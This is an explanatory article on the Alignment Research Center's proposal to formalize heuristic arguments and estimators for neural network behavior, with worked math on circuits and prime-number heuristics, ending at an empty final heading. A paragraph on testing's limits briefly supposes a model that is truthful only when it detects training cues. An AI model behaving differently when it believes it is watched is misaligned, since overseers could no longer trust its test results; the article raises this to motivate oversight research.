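# Heuristic arguments as overturnable explanations of neural network behavior

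## What is proposed, and the problem it answers

A heuristic argument is a chain of deduction that fills its gaps with default assumptions, so it ends in a best estimate rather than a certainty. Mathematicians and physicists have long used such arguments informally, for instance to estimate how common a certain kind of prime number is or how fast heat spreads through a room. Since 2022, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning machine learning systems with human interests, have proposed making this kind of reasoning as precise as formal proof and applying it to neural networks. A heuristic argument that accounts for a particular behavior of a network is called a heuristic explanation. ARC proposed this approach because engineers can produce networks that work very well but still cannot derive from the network itself what it will do.

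### Networks and their behaviors

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might encode a photograph or a passage of text. The calculation runs through a sequence of layers, each made up of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a fixed factor, called a weight. It then adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The numbers that the neurons produce are called activations and, unlike the weights, they depend on the input. If $a$ is the list of activations in one layer, $W$ the table of weights, $b$ the list of constants and $\varphi$ the simple function, the next layer's activations are $\varphi(Wa + b)$.

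A neural network's weights are set by training, not by hand. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. The training program shifts all the weights a little in those directions and repeats the process, which is called gradient descent. In lay terms, the interpretability researcher David Bau says in an interview with Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, that training strengthens connections when the answer is right and weakens them when it is wrong, billions of times over. At the end, the engineer has every weight on disk and can record every activation, which is far more than a neuroscientist gets from a mouse, but still has no account of why the network's calculation works.

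Here, a behavior is a network's average score over a stated distribution of inputs. For a network $f$, an input distribution $D$, and a score $g$ that turns each output into a number, the behavior is $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[g(f(x))]$. If $g$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this average is the network's accuracy. If $g$ is 1 for a disastrous output and 0 otherwise, it is the probability of disaster. The distribution is part of the definition, so accuracy on three-digit addition and accuracy on ten-digit addition are two behaviors. A network might add three-digit numbers almost perfectly and fail on most ten-digit ones, and the two behaviors may need separate explanations.

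In his 2026 statement *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives the example of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model that solves mathematics problems generated at random from a simple distribution at a high rate. The weights and the distribution completely determine that rate, but nobody can work it out by analyzing the weights, so one has to run the model and count the correct answers.

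### Testing, reading and proving

In sampling, or Monte Carlo estimation, the tester draws $n$ inputs at random, runs the network on each, and averages the scores. The typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ regardless of the network's internal structure, and few methods do better for a question like accuracy on arithmetic. Sampling is less informative about rare events. If 100,000 random runs produce no disaster, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. A system that answers ten million requests a day could still fail about 300 times a day.

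Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, identify two more weaknesses of testing a model on samples. A tester can learn little from samples of one distribution about the model's behavior on a new one, and cannot tell from them when the model gives its answer for an unexpected reason. Both weaknesses would matter for a model whose truthfulness depended on cues that it was still in training. It would pass every test that contained those cues, and the tester could not tell from its scores how it would behave without them.

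Mechanistic interpretability looks directly for the reasons behind a network's behavior by trying to work out, in terms people can understand, how the network computes its outputs. Its results have been mixed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers first tried to match single neurons with single concepts and failed, then in 2023 had striking early success with combinations of neurons. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different maps of the same model, and a combination that researchers had labelled "God" turned out to respond to some text with no logical connection to God. Optimism has since returned. In autumn 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of the units he examined in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Zvi, in *I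 Can See Everything*, calls this an important update but denies that it puts a solution in sight. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* also describes the field as very far from solved, but takes seriously the possibility that Cammarata is right.

Even a label on every neuron would not give a number for how often the whole network behaves in a particular way. There is also no agreed way to tell a good account of a network from a merely plausible one. Christiano (2023) makes this complaint about the informality of the whole approach in *Formalizing Explanations of Neural Network Behaviors*. And some networks may not work in a way that people can follow at all.

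Formal verification avoids the vagueness by proving mathematically that a program or network has a stated property, in a form that a computer can check line by line. The crudest such proof tries every input, but there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000. A shorter proof has to use facts about the inside of the network. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* says this is difficult because the proof must allow for every way the parts might interact, including interactions that are incidental to the behavior, and put a worst-case bound on each. Shorter proofs give looser guarantees. Christiano and his co-authors doubt that there is good reason to expect formal proofs of even very simple properties of very small models.

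### Giving up finality

ARC suggests keeping the machine-checkable form of a proof but allowing later arguments to overturn the conclusion. A proof has to rule out every unnoticed relation that could make its conclusion false, while a heuristic argument assumes there is no such relation until someone points one out. This default is called the presumption of independence. For example, if we know the probabilities of two events $A$ and $B$ but know nothing about how they are related, we estimate the probability that both happen as $P(A)\,P(B)$.

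In an appendix on machine learning, Christiano and colleagues place the idea beside its rivals in a small table, which in plainer words looks like this:

| | A person can follow it | A machine can check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Settles the question** | | Formal proof |
| **Can be overturned later** | Interpretability | Formal heuristic argument |

The paper calls the lower row "defeasible", the philosophers' term for a conclusion that is reasonable to accept now but that further considerations could overturn. Before the proposal, the lower right cell was empty because no method gave overturnable conclusions in a form that a machine could check. The upper left cell is blank in the paper too. A textbook proof of a page or two would belong there, but nobody has a candidate for a network with billions of weights.

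Interpretability belongs in the lower row, although its findings often read like settled fact. An example from the Alignment Research Center shows why. Researchers studying an image network found one neuron that detects curves early in the calculation and another that detects them later, and explained the second by the weights that link it to the first. Those weights alone don't guarantee that the second neuron detects curves, because a third neuron, an "anti-curve detector", could cancel the signal. Researchers sensibly assume that no such neuron exists as long as nobody has found one, and that assumption is in effect a heuristic argument. On this view, the proposal would make explicit a kind of reasoning that interpretability researchers already use.

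A program could check that a heuristic argument follows the rules and compute the resulting estimate, but it could not certify that there are no further relations to find. In 2022, this kind of machine checking was more an aim than a method. The paper lists properties that such a program, called a heuristic estimator, should have, but its authors knew of none that had them all.

### How a conclusion gets overturned

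Suppose two colleagues are each late one morning in ten. Someone who knows nothing else about them should estimate that both are late one morning in a hundred. Learning that they share a car should raise the estimate to nearly one in ten. Learning instead that they take turns opening the office, and that whoever has the keys is never late, should lower it to zero. The first estimate was still the right one to make given what was known at the time. Each discovery is a defeater, a consideration that overturns or weakens an argument.

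The same thing happens in mathematics, where chance plays no part. The decimal digits of $\pi$ are completely determined, but nobody has proved what fraction of them are zeros. There are ten possible digits, and no known fact about $\pi$ favors any of them, so the Alignment Research Center treats the digits as uniformly random and estimates 1/10. The actual count is close to that estimate (the first million decimals contain 99,959 zeros), but the argument does not depend on it.

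For the same question about 1/7, the default guess is again 1/10. But long division by 7 has only six possible non-zero remainders, so the digits must start repeating, and they turn out to be 142857 over and over, with no zero. The estimate falls from 1/10 to 0 because of structure, which here means any relation among the parts of an object that makes the default assumption wrong. No one has proved that $\pi$ has no hidden structure with a similar effect. Its estimate stays at 1/10 because mathematicians have looked hard for such structure and found none.

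In a network the parts are activations, and the relations between them are correlations. Take a neuron that adds up inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_i$. The variance of the sum, a measure of how widely it spreads over different inputs, is

$$\sum_i w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i) \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j),$$

where the covariances in the second sum measure how the inputs move together. The presumption of independence sets that second sum to zero, except for the pairs that someone has shown to be related. With two inputs of variance 1 and weights 1 and −1, the default answer is 2. If it then emerges that the earlier layers compute the same quantity twice, so that the two inputs are always equal, they cancel and the answer is 0. A neuron with a thousand inputs has 499,500 such pairs. A proof must bound their combined effect; a heuristic argument has to name the ones that matter.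 Carried from layer to layer, calculations of this sort end in a mechanistic estimate, an estimate of the network's behavior computed from its weights without running samples through it.

### From the 2022 paper to late 2026

The presumption of independence predates 2022. Christiano and colleagues credit essentially their formulation to a blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, and they added the problem of making it formal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had come to that problem through earlier work on latent knowledge, the information that a model has and uses internally but does not report. An early plan, in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, was to formalize heuristic arguments, find explanations for important behaviors, and check whether a given instance of a behavior arose from a given explanation. It identified finding explanations as the step most likely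 to fail. In 2023 Mark Xu discussed the 2022 paper in a long interview with Filan (2023), and that August Christiano presented the idea at the Simons Institute in Berkeley as a notion of explanation "much weaker than proving", in a talk that offered more questions than results. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists later work, including a way to score explanations and a study of rare outputs in small language models. By October 2025, when an ARC researcher gave the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team had turned to simpler networks with random weights and to the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a mechanistic estimate should always be able to do at least as well as sampling. ARC's description of its work changed accordingly, from "formalizing explanations of neural network behaviors" on an older page to "outperforming random sampling" on the current one, with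 formal explanations as the broader goal.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the newest full account of the Alignment Research Center's program, reports an estimator that beats sampling on average for simple networks with random weights. ARC is much less confident about trained networks, which are full of structure. It does not yet have a fully understood, non-trivial example of identifying structure and feeding it into an estimator. This is a serious gap because the whole approach depends on revising estimates when structure is found.

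In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano presents the program as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He supports this with the record of mathematics and physics, where in essentially every case people who met a surprising result eventually found an analysis that roughly agreed with it. *Explaining computational phenomena*, a talk Christiano gave on 31 August 2026, offers a formal version of this conjecture, which he thinks is very likely true. The second bet is that finding an explanation for what a network does is not much harder than finding the network was, so gradient descent, which produced the behavior, could also find the explanation. He gives this bet less than even odds, and puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%.

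## What a heuristic argument takes in and gives out

A computer can check a formal proof because logicians have fixed a language for proofs and a program, the proof verifier, that reads them. The verifier takes a statement and one purported proof, and returns "true" if the proof establishes the statement, "false" if the proof refutes it, and "unknown" if it does neither. Christiano and colleagues want a similar language and program for heuristic arguments. Their program, the heuristic estimator, takes a precisely defined quantity $X$ and a set of arguments $\Pi = \{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n\}$, and always returns a number $G(X \mid \Pi)$, its best guess of $X$ given those arguments. With no arguments, the estimator still returns a default guess, whereas a verifier with no proof could only return "unknown". The estimator can also assess a statement if we let $X$ be 1 when the statement is true and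 0 when it is false, in which case the guess is a probability that the statement is true.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, which is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}$, $\sqrt{102}$ and so on up to $\sqrt{120}$. Before computing any of the twenty digits, one should expect 4.5 from each, the average of 0 to 9, and therefore 90 in total. A proof that the first digit is 5 replaces one 4.5 with a 5, so the estimate rises to 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate is the exact sum, 78.

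The estimator only has to take account of the arguments it receives, so it need not work out those digits itself, though any computer could do so instantly. Its output is no more sophisticated than those arguments. Even its estimate of $2 \cdot 2$ need not be 4 until it is given an argument that includes the multiplication. Proofs involve a similar division of labor, since finding one may take centuries but checking it should be quick and mechanical.

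### Why it needs a set of arguments

A heuristic argument can be overturned, and a second one may weaken it or support the opposite conclusion. The estimator therefore has to combine all the arguments it has, and averaging them is often not the right way to do so. A proof verifier never has to weigh one proof against another, because one valid proof settles the question.

Suppose a manager must assign three people to three shifts, one each. Ana can work any shift, Ben the first or second, and Cal only the first. There are six ways to assign people to shifts, and six of the nine person-and-shift pairs are workable. If we treat the pairs in a roster as independent, each is workable with probability 2/3, so we estimate that there are $6 \times (2/3)^3 = 16/9$ workable rosters.

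One argument is based on the fact that people differ in flexibility. Their chances of fitting a random shift are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which lowers the estimate to $6 \times 1 \times 2/3 \times 1/3 = 4/3$. Another is based on differences between the shifts. All three people can work the first, two can work the second and one can work the third, which also gives 4/3. Averaging the two estimates would still give 4/3, but the arguments rest on different facts, and each lowers the original estimate of 16/9 by a quarter. Applying both reductions gives $16/9 \times 3/4 \times 3/4 = 1$. There is in fact one possible roster, with Cal first, Ben second and Ana third.

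The exact match is luck. In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues derive the rule used here to combine the two arguments, and it applies to a whole class of such counts. The rule uses the presumption of independence again, this time for the two corrections. A general estimator would have to sensibly combine arguments of any kind, including pairs that no mathematician has tried to reconcile.

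### The default and the six properties

For events, the presumption of independence multiplies probabilities. For quantities in general it multiplies expected values:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

If $X$ and $Y$ are each 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, the equation reduces to the rule for events. In general, it is weaker than independence. For example, if $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance and $Y = X^2$, both sides are 0, although $X$ determines $Y$. The equation requires only that $X$ and $Y$ be uncorrelated, which is enough to estimate their product.

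An estimator that used this default carelessly could contradict itself, so Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good one should have.

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | $G(c \mid \Pi) = c$ | The estimate of 7 is 7, whatever the arguments. |
| Linearity | $G(aX + bY \mid \Pi) = a\,G(X \mid \Pi) + b\,G(Y \mid \Pi)$ | If the estimates of $X$ and $Y$ are 3 and 5, the estimate of $2X + Y$ is 11. |
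| Respect for proofs | Any proof that $X \geq 0$ has a counterpart among the arguments that keeps $G(X \mid \Pi) \geq 0$ | After a proof that a count cannot be negative, no further argument pushes its estimate below 0. |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on $X$ leaves its estimate alone | A proof that 17 is prime does not move the estimate for the zeros in $\pi$. |
| Repetition and order | Only the set of arguments matters | Supplying the proof about $\sqrt{101}$ twice, or after the one about $\sqrt{102}$, changes nothing. |
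| Independence | $G(XY \mid \Pi) = G(X \mid \Pi)\,G(Y \mid \Pi)$ if no argument relates $X$ and $Y$ | Two unrelated yes-or-no quantities, each at 1/2, have a product at 1/4. |

Linearity and respect for proofs are stronger in combination than they look. A proof that $X = Y$ amounts to two proofs, that $X - Y \geq 0$ and that $Y - X \geq 0$. Once it is given them, an estimator with both properties must give $X$ and $Y$ the same estimate from then on, however differently the two expressions are written.

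The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal. Nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant, or when it gives a reason to think that two quantities are related. A mathematician can usually tell in a particular case, but a program needs an explicit rule.

### An estimator that fails

Christiano and colleagues consider and reject a more cautious estimator, which drops the presumption of independence and uses only what can be proved. Every argument it takes is a proof that $X$ lies between two bounds. The estimator returns the midpoint between the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound. This estimate is well defined, and it doesn't depend on the order of the proofs or on whether any are repeated.

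Let $A$ and $B$ each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Each of the four possible cases corresponds to a product that is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise: $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. We can prove only that each product lies between 0 and 1, so the midpoint estimator gives each one 1/2, and the four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the cases must hold, so the sum of the products is provably 1, and the estimator gives 1 for the sum. Its estimate of the sum therefore differs from the sum of its estimates, which violates linearity.

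Assuming independence would have given each case 1/4 and avoided the contradiction. The midpoint estimator fails because it treats each product as a separate unknown, although the products are built from the same two unknowns.

### A circuit, gate by gate

Christiano and colleagues recommend Boolean circuits as a more demanding test. A Boolean circuit passes bits, each 0 or 1, through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The task is to estimate the fraction of possible inputs for which the last gate outputs 1. Anyone can try all eight combinations of three input bits, but no computer could try every combination of 300.

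Their worked example has three input bits, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and uses the simplest possible estimator, which treats the two inputs of every gate as independent. The wiring below reproduces all the values they report.

| Gate | Computes | Estimate | True fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | $z_1$ OR $z_2$ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| $q$ | $z_2$ OR $z_3$ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| $s$ | $z_1$ XOR $z_3$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
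| $u$ | $p$ AND $s$ | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| $v$ | $q$ AND $s$ | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| output | $u$ XOR $v$ | 30/64 | 2/8 |

Each input bit is 1 half the time. An OR gate outputs 0 only if both of its inputs are 0, which gives $1 - 1/2 \times 1/2 = 3/4$. The first XOR gate gives 1/2, and each AND gate gives $3/4 \times 1/2 = 3/8$. The last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of $u$ and $v$ is 1, so the estimate is

$$\tfrac{3}{8} \cdot \tfrac{5}{8} + \tfrac{5}{8} \cdot \tfrac{3}{8} = \tfrac{30}{64}.$$

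In fact the circuit outputs 1 for only two of the eight inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and 2/8 is 16/64.

The first five estimates are exact, even though $p$ and $s$ both depend on $z_1$. All of the error comes from the last gate. Both $u$ and $v$ take $s$ as an input, so they are both 0 whenever $s$ is 0. They are both 1 for a quarter of all inputs, but would both be 1 for only 9/64 if they were independent. They therefore differ less often than the estimator assumes, so the estimate is too high.

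A second argument can now account for the shared input $s$. If $s$ is 0, the output is 0. If $s$ is 1, $u$ and $v$ equal $p$ and $q$, each of which is 1 three-quarters of the time. Treating $p$ and $q$ as independent in that case gives $2 \times 3/4 \times 1/4 = 3/8$, and halving it for the chance that $s$ is 1 gives 12/64. This follows a rule that Christiano and colleagues adopt unchanged from Terence Tao's blog post, which is to treat two events with an obvious correlation as independent given whatever causes the correlation.

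The new estimate is much closer but slightly too low. When $s$ is 1, $z_1$ and $z_3$ are opposite, so $p$ and $q$ are never both 0, although they would be one time in sixteen if they were independent. A third argument can correct for this. When $s$ is 1, $p$ and $q$ are both 1 if $z_2$ is 1, and exactly one of them is 1 if $z_2$ is 0. Since $s$ is 1 on half of all inputs, and the output is 1 on half of those, the estimate becomes the true 16/64.

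A large circuit has too many connections of this kind to follow them all, so the arguments have to specify which relations the estimator tracks, and the estimator has to fill in the rest consistently. For example, it might be given how each pair among three gates is related and still have to estimate how often all three output 1. Multiplying the three separate frequencies would ignore the information about the pairs. Christiano and colleagues think extending the presumption of independence to cases like this is the largest difficulty that separates formalizing heuristic arguments from formalizing proofs.

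### When a formalization would count as a success

An estimator could have all six properties and still give no weight to arguments that mathematicians would accept. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a test against examples. Each example consists of a quantity $X$, an informal argument about it, and the value $\mu$ the argument gives for $X$. In one example, $X$ is the number of twin primes below some limit and $\mu$ is the usual estimate.

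Another example is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, gives an output of all zeros. If we treat the inputs of each internal operation as independent, the output looks like 256 fair coin flips, so each input has a $2^{-256}$ chance of giving all zeros. There are $2^{256}$ inputs, and if we treat them as independent too, the chance that at least one gives all zeros is about $1 - 1/e$, or 63%.

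The estimator passes on an example if

$$\exists\, \pi \;\; \forall\, \Pi \ni \pi: \quad G(X \mid \Pi) \approx \mu.$$

Some formal version $\pi$ of the informal argument must keep the estimate near $\mu$ whenever it is included, even if someone has picked the other arguments to mislead. How near the estimate must stay depends on the example. Trying one input to SHA-256 and not getting zeros should lower the estimate by about $2^{-256}$, which is harmless. An argument that moved it by $2^{-128}$ would be a major development in code-breaking.

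This condition largely preserves the openness to revision that makes the arguments heuristic, because it applies only to examples where a large revision would astonish experts. An argument that produces such a revision is probably spurious, but it could be sound. If number theorists discovered a hidden pattern in the twin primes, an ideal estimator would take it into account and fail the test on that example. Nobody has a definition of "spurious argument", so the condition serves as a practical substitute.

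It is also too easy to meet on a fixed list of examples, since a programmer could build the expected answers into the estimator. So Christiano and his co-authors planned to keep a large private set for judging proposals.

### How far anyone has got

A fast program can satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs, at least for Boolean circuits. Neyman (2024) proves this in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, by constructing one. He uses a narrower form of linearity, which requires the estimate for a circuit to equal the average of the estimates for the same circuit with a chosen input bit fixed at 0 and at 1. Respect for proofs covers any proven linear inequality between the output frequencies of several circuits.

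His algorithm collects all the inequalities that the arguments prove, adds the equations that must hold between versions of one circuit with different bits fixed, and uses linear programming to find numbers that satisfy them all. It uses these numbers to build a simple additive model of what the circuit does on each input, then averages the model to get its estimate. The running time is polynomial in the length of the circuit and the arguments.

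Good arguments can produce informative estimates. Neyman generated ten thousand random logical formulas, each with ten variables and five clauses, where each clause fails for one of the eight settings of its three variables. On average, such a formula is true for $(7/8)^5$, or about 51%, of all settings. Correcting this average for each variable, based on how the formula uses it, gives estimates that account for 78% of the variance in the true fractions. The algorithm gives exactly these estimates if its arguments are proofs of the average and of the quantities used in the corrections.

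With poor arguments the results are arbitrary, because many sets of numbers may fit the same inequalities and the algorithm takes whichever it finds. Taking the center of all the solutions would remove this arbitrariness, but it fails the test of irrelevant arguments. For example, given three circuits about which nothing is known, this method correctly estimates each at 1/2. Adding a fourth circuit that outputs 1 when all three do, together with the inequalities that hold for any such combination, gives no information about the first three circuits, but it moves the estimate for each of them to 14/25.

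Neyman also proves that, unless P = PP, no fast estimator can be linear, respect proofs, and always give estimates of a frequency between 0 and 1. If P = PP, computers could quickly solve a class of counting problems that almost all experts consider intractable.

The proof uses a set of easy arguments to determine every value the estimator gives. Take a formula with $k$ clauses, and consider the family of formulas that use the same variables in the same places but differ in which settings make each clause fail. Call one formula with one setting of its variables a case, with value 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. One short proof shows that the average over all cases is $(7/8)^k$. For each clause, eight more proofs, one for each way the clause can fail, show that the formula is false when the clause fails that way. By linearity, the estimates for the cases covered by any one of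 these proofs must average 0, so if none can be negative, they are all 0. The remaining cases make up $(7/8)^k$ of the total. Their estimates can be at most 1, so all of them must be exactly 1 for the overall average to be $(7/8)^k$. The estimator is then right about every case, and so about every formula in the family. It could count the solutions of any formula of this type, which is one of the problems thought intractable.

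A fast estimator for circuits must therefore give up one of the three requirements. If it keeps linearity and respect for proofs, it will sometimes return a frequency below 0 or above 1, at least until someone supplies a proof that rules this out for that circuit. An estimate outside this range can be as accurate as one inside it. If the true value is 0.1, for example, estimates of −0.2 and 0.4 are equally far off. Still, the 2022 paper had envisaged assigning statements probabilities that always lie between 0 and 1. Jenner (2022), an outside researcher, notes in the short summary *ARC paper* that cumulant propagation, the one estimator developed in the 2022 paper, can behave pathologically. Its estimates, too, often fall outside that range.

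No known estimator has all six properties. In October 2024 Christiano and colleagues still described finding a reasonable one as an important and difficult open problem, and no later solution appears to have been published. They had tried to narrow the search by adding another property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the twenty-digit example, the estimator's best guess of its estimate after it is given the proof about $\sqrt{101}$ should be its present estimate, 90. If a rise were predictable, the present estimate should already include it. But a program could satisfy this rule by detecting questions about its own output and repeating its current estimate, without getting any better at combining arguments.

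They then tried requiring that errors average out over a random family of problems. For counts like the roster example, the standard statistical method for this sometimes returns a negative number, even when the table has no negative entries. The choice of family is also arbitrary, and they concluded that the approach was unlikely to succeed. Neyman is not convinced that the right list of properties has been found. Two of the six properties still have no exact statement, so nobody could fully verify a claim to have met all six.

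## Probabilistic arguments about prime numbers and equations

No existing program can judge heuristic arguments in general, but number theorists have made such arguments by hand for about a century. The prime numbers are not random, but treating them as random often gives an estimate where nobody has a proof, and a computer can compare that estimate with an actual count.

### Twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. Mathematicians believe there are infinitely many such pairs but have not proved it. To estimate how many there are below a limit $N$, we can start from the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in $\ln x$ numbers near a large $x$ is prime. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so about one number in 14 near a million is prime.

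A random number $x$ up to $N$ is therefore prime with probability of roughly $1/\ln N$, and so is $x+2$. Nobody can calculate the probability that both are prime. If we presume that the two events are independent, the expected number of pairs is

$$N \times \frac{1}{\ln N} \times \frac{1}{\ln N} = \frac{N}{(\ln N)^2}.$$

Below one million this gives 5,239 pairs, but the true count is 8,169.

Part of the shortfall comes from an overlooked relation. Every prime except 2 is odd, so if $x$ is prime, $x+2$ is odd too and is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. The prime 3 has the opposite effect. Neither $x$ nor $x+2$ is a multiple of 3 only when $x$ leaves remainder 2, which happens a third of the time, whereas independence would give $2/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$. The estimate therefore needs a factor of 3/4. For any odd prime $p$ the factor is

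$$\frac{1 - 2/p}{(1 - 1/p)^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{(p-1)^2},$$

or 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The product of these factors over all odd primes is the twin prime constant, $C_2 = 0.660\ldots$ Together with the factor of 2 for oddness, it multiplies the estimate by 1.32, to 6,917.

The rest of the shortfall comes from using $1/\ln N$ for every number up to $N$, although smaller numbers are more often prime. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood's 1923 conjecture uses the density at each point instead:

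$$2C_2 \int_2^N \frac{dt}{(\ln t)^2}.$$

This gives 8,248 pairs below one million, within 1% of the true count. If pairs occurred independently at random, the count would typically vary by about $\sqrt{8248}$, or 91, so an error of 79 is no larger than we would expect.

The first version of the argument also applies to pairs of consecutive numbers, $x$ and $x+1$. It gives the same 5,239 pairs below one million and, since $N/(\ln N)^2$ grows without limit, infinitely many pairs with probability 1. But the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues use this case to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The probability of 1 accounts for chance, but not for an overlooked relation between $x$ being prime and $x+1$ being prime. Chance alone can change a count substantially over a short range. They expect about one twin pair between 10,000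 and 10,100, and there are four, but a difference of this size is no reason to distrust the method.

Both stages of this argument follow rules from Terence Tao's 2012 blog post on the ABC conjecture. The first estimate uses his basic heuristic, the presumption of independence. The second uses his advanced heuristic, which also corrected the circuit estimate for a shared input. For twin primes, the correlation comes from the remainders that $x$ leaves when divided by small primes.

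### A product that misses by a constant

The twin prime estimate took the density $1/\ln x$ from a theorem. We might hope to derive that density from the presumption of independence as well. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and a prime $p$ divides one number in $p$. If divisibility by different primes is independent, the probability that $x$ is prime is the product of $(1 - 1/p)$ over all smaller primes. But Franz Mertens proved in 1874 that

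$$\prod_{p \le z}\left(1 - \frac{1}{p}\right) \approx \frac{e^{-\gamma}}{\ln z} = \frac{0.561\ldots}{\ln z},$$

where $\gamma = 0.577\ldots$ is Euler's constant. Multiplying over all the primes up to $x$ therefore gives little more than half the true density. We could equally well stop at $\sqrt{x}$, because a number that is not prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The result is then $1.12/\ln x$, which is 12% too high. Near one million, the two versions give 4.1% and 8.1%, and the truth is 7.2%.

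Christiano and colleagues derive $1/\ln x$ from this product by assuming that the smaller primes follow the same unknown density and solving for the self-consistent density. The answer is correct, but the real primes do not satisfy the equation used to derive it, because for them the product and the density differ by 44%.

Hardy and Littlewood had noticed the problem. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, quote them as saying that the choice between two cutoffs is enough to show the argument is unsatisfactory. Hardy and Littlewood added, "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics."

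Independence fails here because the range is too short. Remainders on division by different primes are exactly independent over a block of consecutive numbers whose length is the product of those primes. For the primes up to 1,000, that product has more than 400 digits, so the first million numbers are a tiny and untypical part of the block. George Pólya suggested using only the primes up to about $x^{0.56}$, which makes the product of the factors $1 - 1/p$ about $1/\ln x$. This corrects the constant, but only because he chose the cutoff to match a density he already knew.

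The twin prime correction avoids this problem because it uses only ratios, in which the faulty constant cancels. The cutoff also hardly matters, because the factors approach 1 quickly (for $p = 101$ the factor is already 0.9999).

### Random sets in place of the primes

In 1936 Harald Cramér replaced the primes with a random set, which each number $n$ from 3 upward joins independently with probability $1/\ln n$. Anything true of this set with probability 1 becomes a conjecture about the primes. For instance, the number of members up to $x$ differs from $\int_2^x dt/\ln t$ by not much more than $\sqrt{x}$. The same statement about the primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproven. In the random set, the longest gap between members below $x$ is about $(\ln x)^2$. Among the primes up to $10^{18}$, the gap that comes closest to this length follows 1,693,182,318,746,371 and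 is 1,132 long, or 92% of $(\ln x)^2$.

The model is wrong about small patterns. About half its members are even, and it contains infinitely many runs of three consecutive numbers, although no three consecutive numbers are all prime. One might expect such faults to average out over a long interval, and in Cramér's model they do. An interval of length $(\ln x)^3$ starting at $x$ contains about $(\ln x)^2$ members, with a percentage error that shrinks to zero as $x$ grows. Near $10^{100}$, such an interval covers about 12 million numbers.

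In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the primes do not behave this way. For any fixed $A$ above 1, the count of primes in intervals of length $(\ln x)^A$ differs from the expected number by some fixed percentage, above it for some arbitrarily large $x$ and below it for others. These exceptions are rare, since Atle Selberg had shown, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the expected count is right for almost all $x$ once the interval is much longer than $(\ln x)^2$. The exceptions come from the small primes, which Cramér's model ignores.

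Andrew Granville's correction excludes every number that has a prime factor up to a bound slightly below $\ln x$, and raises the probability for the remaining numbers to keep the overall density right. This restores the twin prime constant and the effect Maier found, and changes the expected longest gap to at least $1.12\,(\ln x)^2$.

The factor of 1.12 is the same factor by which the product up to $\sqrt{x}$ was too high. Suppose $a$ is a multiple of all the small primes. Then each number $a + m$ just after it has a small prime factor exactly when $m$ does. If $m$ runs up to about $(\ln x)^2$ and the small primes run up to about $\ln x$, the square root of that, then almost every $m$ with no small prime factor is itself prime. The product overestimates the number of primes in that range by a factor of 1.12, so fewer numbers than usual just after $a$ are candidates for being prime, and a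 long gap is more likely.

Banks and colleagues make the sieve random. For each prime $p$ up to Pólya's cutoff, they pick one remainder at random and delete every number that leaves it when divided by $p$. The ordinary sieve always deletes the numbers with remainder 0. The surviving set satisfies Hardy and Littlewood's formulas for a wide range of patterns, with an error of about $\sqrt{x}$ for many of them, far smaller than in Granville's model. This model is harder to analyze, however. The longest gap is again at least about $1.12\,(\ln x)^2$, but its exact size depends on an unsolved problem about how few numbers can survive a sieve in a short interval.

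The authors conjecture that the primes have similar gaps. Known gaps do not yet support this. They closely fit a formula slightly below Cramér's original $(\ln x)^2$, and none up to $10^{18}$ reaches even Cramér's value. If the better models are right, this pattern must eventually break, at numbers beyond those checked so far. A modeler cannot improve the fit by adding just any facts about the primes, since Christiano and colleagues note that a free choice of facts could lead to any conclusion.

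### Fermat's equation

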